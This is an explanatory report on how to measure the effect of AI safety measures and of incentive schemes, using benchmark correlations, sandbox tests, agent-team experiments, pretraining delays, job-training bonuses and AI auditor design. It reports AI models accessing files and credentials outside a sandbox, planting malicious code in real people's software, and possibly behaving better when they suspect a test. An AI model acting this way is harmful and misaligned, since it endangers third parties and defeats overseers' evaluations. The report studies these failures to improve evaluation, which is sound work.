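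The way a benchmark is scored can be enough to tie its results to a model's accuracy. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. On one set of questions, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

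A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve as models get more capable, even without work aimed at it, so such work may add little. The property can still be important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one. Correlations across models are also weak evidence about causes. Developers with larger budgets may do more safety training as well as build more capable models, and the method would attribute the effects of both to capability. The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now very old, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change.

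### Compare safety scores at equal capability

An evaluator can use the same data to ask whether a model is safer than others of its capability. This is regression adjustment with capability as the recorded trait. Suppose the line that best fits many models' scores is

predicted safety = 20 + 0.8 × capability.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50 | 70 |
| Safety score | 63 | 75 |
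| Predicted safety score | 60 | 76 |
| Difference from prediction | +3 | −1 |

The new model's safety score is 12 points higher than its predecessor's, but the predecessor scored slightly above the usual level for its capability and the new model scores slightly below. The developer can truthfully say that the new model is safer on this test, though it has no basis for crediting its safety team with the 12 points.

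As with training centers, a difference of zero doesn't rule out an effect, because the other models had safety training too. The line is also least reliable for the most capable models, because there are few others to compare them with. A hospital choosing a model should care about its actual safety score, since a model can be safer than others of similar capability and still make dangerous mistakes.

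### Why a better successor proves little

Claude Mythos 5.2 seems much safer than Mythos 5. Pogorelec reports that, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the permitted area in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so the drop can't be credited to any one safety measure.

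The choice of baseline matters as well. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from several companies, but they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 broke the rules only 0.2 percentage points less often than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which broke them in 3.3 percent of the sandbox scenarios. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the company's behavior tests had placed it roughly level with Opus 4.8.

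Newer models may also behave well because they suspect a test. In the UK tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI. Suppose the same were true in the sandbox tests, and the model broke the rules in 2 percent of the scenarios where it had this suspicion and 30 percent of the others. The overall rate would be

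0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 30 ≈ 3.1 percent,

the same as the published figure. In real use, where the model would have less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be much closer to 30 percent. Nothing in the published rate shows that this is happening, but nothing in it rules it out.

Suspicion can also make behavior worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So we can't assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being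 tested.

An evaluator could remove signs of a test, such as implausibly convenient passwords, from a random half of the scenarios. If the model breaks the rules more often in that half, the signs were making it look safer.

### Change one thing and keep the model

A cleaner design keeps the model fixed and changes only the safeguard. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Aligning AI Teams* to study why AI agents that behave well alone can behave worse in a team, and what would help. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught among 100 test patients.

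In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers then gave the team one extra measure at a time and ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. The table shows the average gain over the team with no extra measure, after adjusting for differences between models.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Share of gain linked to testing, finding and fixing problems |
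|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, not significant | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with both the specification and the lead | +32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Only combining a lead with a specification reliably brought the teams back to the level of single agents. This combination was also the most reliable measure in a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, though with one model it closed only part of the gap. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics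 scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the gains. It comes from an AI model that read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The researchers interpret the pattern as diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves the whole to others. But they did not assign which agents would test the program, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions not to let it. In the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

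A higher safety score in this study also came at a price. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the agents were supposed to keep the average at $1,000 or less while catching 95 percent of cases. That was impossible. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 patients, they had to treat at least 27, for an average of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that treated everyone would have scored perfectly on safety. The study therefore shows that a safety lead makes a team more cautious, but it doesn't show that the lead produces a better program for the same money. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their target, which is reasonable if that agent's judgment is sound.

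Their results also support Ren and colleagues' warning that nobody can tell by argument alone whether a safety problem will shrink as models improve. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 points lower on safety than the single agent in the sepsis task, the largest gap of all. In the recommender task, the gap with the same model was 3 points, the smallest.

A company can test a training method in the same way by taking one saved version of a model, training one copy with the method and one without, and giving both the same tests. Training involves chance, so several pairs are better than one. Doing this for a frontier model's entire training would be very expensive, but a company can do it for just the last stage, or use smaller models, though results from those may not carry over to larger ones.

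Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in Fable but not in Mythos. Giving both the same dangerous requests would show how much the safeguards change the answers, without training another model. Comparing misuse by their customers would mix the effect of the safeguards with differences between the customers, because Anthropic vets the organizations that get Mythos.

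### When a safeguard should not be withheld

None of these comparisons measures how much harm a safeguard prevents among real users. Withholding the safeguard from a random group of users would measure it, but for some safeguards that would be unethical. JTPA had too few places for everyone who qualified, so a lottery was one way to ration them. A filter can be applied to every user, and the people put at risk by withholding it are often third parties who never agreed to an experiment.

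The number of cases needed makes the problem worse. Suppose serious harm follows one request in a million without a filter and one in two million with it. By the rule of thumb used for developer trials, detecting that difference takes about 48 million requests in each group. There would be about 48 harms in the group without the filter and 24 in the group with it, so the company would have to allow about 24 preventable harms to learn that its filter works. That may be acceptable if the harm is a spam message, but not if it is a poisoning.

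Withholding a safeguard is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps and the possible damage is small and reversible. A reminder to check legal citations is a good candidate for a holdout, since it might prevent mistakes or might only annoy people. A filter against biological weapons is a bad candidate because withholding it could cause severe and irreversible harm.

For dangerous cases, a company can keep the existing protection in place and randomly assign an additional one, such as a second filter. It can also randomize blocking only for borderline requests, where experts disagree about whether blocking does more good than harm. The result applies only to those requests, but they are the ones for which the company has to choose a threshold. If a new safeguard can't reach everyone at once, the company can choose by lottery who gets it first, and the study doesn't lengthen the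 average wait.

Simulation is the remaining option, and often the best one for rare catastrophes. The study by Srinivasan and colleagues used synthetic records of sepsis patients, so nobody died when a team missed a case. This evidence is less certain when models recognize that they are in a simulation, but it is still better than a count of blocks.

### A six-week delay judged by its effect

A delay is also a safety intervention, but neither its length nor the number of blocked requests measures impact. In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few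 months apart.

*Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of 2 to 3 days for how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is small because it assumes that research continues during the pause. When the training run starts, it can use everything researchers learned in the meantime, so the company loses only six weeks of help from the new model. A much simpler calculation than the project's shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, the company loses 42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress by doing without it for 42 days. If the model would make research 50 percent faster, the company loses 21 days.

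Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a finished model for AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

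A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model, while Anthropic postponed a single run. The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the shorter wait assume it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. All are medians, and Lifland stresses the large uncertainty in the longer wait's figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waits of 14 and 60 days would postpone superintelligence by 37 and 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for Lifland's.

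The 2 to 3 days cover only the pause in pretraining. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow Anthropic down more. Amodei's main reason for the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. The delay could achieve that without postponing dangerous capabilities at all. To judge it by that aim, an evaluator would have to find out what Anthropic fixed before January that it would not have fixed if training had begun in November.

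## Decide what to reward

A measure can be good enough to inform a decision but still be a bad basis for awarding money or approval, because people change their behavior once a reward depends on it. Economists have worked out when tying rewards to a measure does more harm than good.

### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to neglect what the tests don't measure.

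The right size for a bonus depends on what it displaces. If the measure is exact, their model gives

best bonus = value of the measured work − value of the other work it displaces.

Suppose an extra hour spent placing trainees in jobs is worth $30 and an hour spent teaching them a trade is worth $40. If each extra hour of placement work takes half an hour from teaching, the best bonus is $30 − 0.5 × $40 = $10. If it takes a full hour, the result is −$10, so the center should pay no bonus, even though placement work is valuable and easy to measure. But if placement work makes teaching easier, perhaps because staff learn what employers want, the best bonus is more than $30.

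Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can work better than any bonus when the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can shift time freely between tasks and will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An employer in this position can still restrict what workers do, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) adds that choosing the right manager can offset some of the distortion.

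### How closely the measure matches the goal

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) concerns a measure that responds to the right activities in the wrong proportions. Suppose one unit of effort on teaching raises trainees' lasting earnings by 3 and the center's score by 1, while one unit on job-search help raises earnings by 1 and the score by 3. The cost to staff of each activity is half the square of the effort they put into it, so staff who receive a bonus of b per point put b units into teaching and 3b into job-search help.

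| | Teaching | Job search | Score | Gain in earnings | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.6 per point | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bonus of 1.2 per point | 1.2 | 3.6 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Best possible effort | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the bonus doubles the score and wipes out the net gain. Even the best bonus, 0.6, achieves only 36 percent of the possible net gain. That share depends on how well the two sets of responses match:

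(3 × 1 + 1 × 3)² / [(3² + 1²) × (1² + 3²)] = 36 / 100.

If the score instead rose by 3 for teaching and 2 for job search, the share would be 93 percent.

Before rewarding a score, the designer therefore needs to know whether the things staff would do to raise it would also raise impact. A correlation between score and impact across trainees is not enough to show this.

### The case for rewarding outcomes anyway

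Outcome measures are cheap and quickly available, and the alternatives have faults too. Barnow and Smith point out that a fixed-price contract leaves local agencies free to pursue their own aims, such as giving a little training to many voters instead of enough to fewer people. Reimbursing costs encourages overspending. A flawed bonus may be better than either. In the example above, staff would have made no effort without the bonus, and it produced a net gain of 1.8.

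Standards may also make staff work harder for everyone, a benefit the JTPA test of scores against impacts could not detect. But Barnow and Smith found that little or nothing was known about whether standards made training centers more efficient.

A British pilot provides some evidence on effort. Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, studied the pilot at Jobcentre Plus, the agency that places unemployed people in jobs and administers benefits. From April 2002 to March 2003, staff in 17 of its 90 districts could earn a bonus if their whole district met targets for job placements and four kinds of quality. They received no bonus unless the district met at least two of the five targets. Meeting all five earned them a bonus of roughly 8 percent of average pay.

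On average, the scheme had no significant effect on placements. In the smallest quarter of offices, with fewer than 12 front-line staff, placements per worker rose by about 21 percent, while the effect in large offices was negligible. Burgess and colleagues think this is because people in a small office can see who isn't doing their share. In a district of several hundred people, one person's effort hardly changes the chance of a bonus.

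None of the three kinds of quality that could be studied changed measurably. That fits the theory, because the agency counted every placement but checked quality only through samples and surveys across each district. The rule that a district had to meet at least two targets may have kept staff from neglecting quality altogether.

The finding for small offices is promising but fragile. The government did not assign the scheme at random, and the researchers had no data from before it began. The gain was no longer statistically significant when they left out offices that the agency reorganized during the pilot. An earlier version of the paper (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2012) reported a negative effect in large teams.

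Burgess and colleagues estimate that bonuses in small offices cost £74 per extra placement, less than a quarter of the cost of getting the same result by hiring more staff. However, placements measure outcomes rather than impact. If half the extra people placed would soon have found similar jobs on their own, the bonuses cost £148 per job gained, which might still be good value.

### Staff learn, so the rules must change

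Drawing on JTPA, *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) concludes that even small awards can have strong effects because they build managers' reputations. But even the Illinois caseworkers who skimmed said they gave the standards little weight. Less encouragingly, much of the ingenuity that the awards inspired went into bookkeeping.

Heckman and colleagues also warn that staff discover a measure's weaknesses through daily use. Suppose staff in the Baker example learn to time exits, which raises the score by 4 per unit of effort but doesn't raise earnings. With the bonus still at 0.6, they put 2.4 units of effort into timing exits. The score rises from 6 to 15.6, but the net gain of 1.8 becomes a loss of about 1.1. The best bonus falls to 0.23, which achieves only 14 percent of the possible gain.

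Designers therefore have to keep reviewing the rules, and Heckman and colleagues think this takes more work than governments have expected. Once the rewards begin, an evaluator should also test again whether scores track impact, because a measure that tracked it before the rewards may stop doing so.

Revising targets can encourage centers to hold back if each center's next target depends on its last result. Suppose a center can place 60 percent of its trainees every year, this year's target is 50 percent, and next year's target will be this year's result plus 2 points. If the center places 60 percent now, it will miss next year's target of 62 percent, but if it places only 55 percent, next year's target will be 57 percent and it can meet both. The introduction to the volume edited by Heckman and colleagues describes this incentive under JTPA and its successor, where officials wanted to show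 continuous improvement. Basing a center's target on other centers' results would weaken the incentive.

### Compare the remedies

The most direct way to discourage cream skimming is to pay more for hard cases. The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. The maximum payment per person ranged from about £3,800 for young jobseekers to £13,700 for some people who had been on sickness benefits. In 2014, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the higher payments had not stopped contractors from concentrating on easy cases ("creaming") and giving little help to the hardest ones ("parking").

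One reason is that the payment groups were mostly based on the type of benefit people received, and people on the same benefit can have very different prospects. The payments may also have been too small. Suppose £1,000 of extra help would raise someone's chance of a lasting job from 5 percent to 10 percent. The contractor would break even only if it were paid £1,000 / 0.05 = £20,000 for a lasting job, which is more than the programme's highest payment.

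Adjusting targets for case mix, as WIOA does, costs little and reduces the penalty for serving people with recorded disadvantages. In Job Corps, however, this adjustment did not make ratings track impacts.

Occasional experiments can estimate how many applicants would find jobs without the program. Suppose a lottery at a few centers shows that 60 percent of applicants with recent work would, compared with 20 percent of those without it. The government could then pay every center only for placements above those rates. A center that places 70 of 100 applicants with recent work would get credit for 10, and one that places 45 of 100 applicants without it would get credit for 25. Centers could still pick the best prospects within each group. The rates would also go out of date, so the government would have to repeat the lottery every few years.

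When outsiders measure performance, providers can't choose what to report or when. Jobcentre Plus, for example, sent assessors posing as customers to its offices. This makes the numbers more accurate, but even an accurate placement rate is not an estimate of impact. Of these remedies, only the experiment measures impact, but the others make it safer to rely on routine scores between experiments.

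### "Value-added earnings" without a comparison group

A new US rule shows how easily an outcome can take the name of an impact. Since July 2026, students have been able to use Pell Grants, federal aid for students with low incomes, for job training that lasts at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. The final rule, the Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), bars a program from charging more than its "value-added earnings":

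value-added earnings = adjusted median earnings of completers − 150 percent of the poverty guideline for one person.

The median covers only Pell recipients who finished the program and are working. The department usually adjusts it for local prices. If the result is zero or negative, the program loses its eligibility.

The poverty guideline doesn't depend on who enrolls, so it can't be used to estimate what a program's students would have earned without the program. In this hypothetical example, 150 percent of the guideline is $24,000 and each program charges $4,000.

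| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Median earnings of completers | $44,000 | $26,000 |
| What they would have earned anyway | $43,000 | $18,000 |
| "Value-added earnings" under the rule | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Impact | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Program A could raise its price to $20,000 and still pass. A college that wants to keep its programs eligible has a reason to recruit people who already earn well, much as JTPA centers did.

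The rule has some good features. A federal agency supplies the earnings data, so colleges can't choose which jobs to report. The rule leaves out anyone who was enrolled in another educational program during the year measured, so programs aren't penalized, as they were under JTPA, when trainees go on to college. Programs must also meet separate standards for completion and job placement, so they can't ignore people who drop out or find no work. The formula is a reasonable limit on what a college may charge for training that leads to low-paid jobs, but it does not measure value-added.

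The Department of Education makes a similar mistake about a related rule, which compares the earnings of other programs' graduates with those of people who have less education. Its fact sheet *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026) says programs must show that graduates are "earning more than if they had never enrolled." The comparison can't show this, because people who enroll may differ from those who don't.

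The government still has time to do better before the Workforce Pell test takes effect. People who finish in 2026–27 will first count toward the price limit for 2030–31, under the definitions in the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Simplified Workforce Pell Final Rule*. The Department of Education declined to apply an interim version of the test in the early years, according to the Presidents Forum's *Workforce Pell Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, programs with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, and the government could compare the earnings of winners and losers.

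### What a leaderboard and a purchaser should reward

A leaderboard gives AI developers publicity, which can motivate them as strongly as money. Its operator should rank models on new tasks that developers have not seen, because the easiest way to raise a score on such tasks is to build a better model. The operator should also keep a second measure that is not publicly ranked, such as expert ratings of ordinary work. If ranked scores rise by 10 points in six months while the experts see no improvement, developers have probably learned to raise their scores without making their models better.

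A purchaser can go further and estimate impact. Suppose a company pays $1 for each customer question its AI agent resolves, and the agent resolves 6,300 out of 9,000, or 70 percent. The company sends another 1,000 questions, chosen at random, to its old help system, which resolves 55 percent. The agent therefore added about 1,350 resolutions (15 percent of 9,000). The company paid $6,300, so each added resolution cost about $4.67. The company should use that $4.67 to decide whether to renew the contract and at what price.

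The buyer need not pay the vendor based on how many more questions the new system resolves than the old one, since the vendor has no control over how good the old system is. If courtesy or accuracy matters and is hard to check, a flat fee with the option to cancel may work better than any payment per question. For the same reason, a company shouldn't reward its programmers for the share of code that AI writes, because they may produce more code and review it less carefully.

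### What a safety auditor should reward

Safety auditors will soon face this choice at the largest US AI companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table lists what an auditor or board could check before giving a company credit.

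| Deadline | Commitment | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Share of staged incidents the team catches |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Share of planted faults the auditor finds |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Whether the company keeps to its dates |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the controls stop staged violations |
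| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the company fixes the problems the committee identifies |

All five commitments cover activities, so a company could meet every deadline without making its models safer. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, minimum standards are a sensible place to start. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory favors restrictions over rewards when results are hard to measure, and serious AI accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a company has become safer.

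According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. An auditor can test this directly by staging attempts at such access in a sealed environment and counting how many the controls stop.

The auditors need testing too. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells assessments of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because an auditor who hopes the company will rehire it has a reason to be lenient. Paying auditors for each problem they report would instead encourage them to report trivial ones. A fixed fee avoids both incentives if someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

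Whoever chooses the auditor can judge its work by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Suppose two auditors each report eight real problems at similar companies, but the first finds 16 of 20 planted faults and the second finds only 5. If real problems are about as hard to find as planted ones, the first company had about 8 / 0.8 = 10 real problems and the second had about 8 / 0.25 = 32. The second auditor therefore missed about 24 real problems, even though it reported as many as the first.

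Auditors and governments should not base approval on a low number of reported incidents, since a company can lower that number by monitoring less. It would be safer to require companies to report incidents, penalize them for hiding any, and give them credit for problems they find and fix, once an outsider confirms that the fix works.
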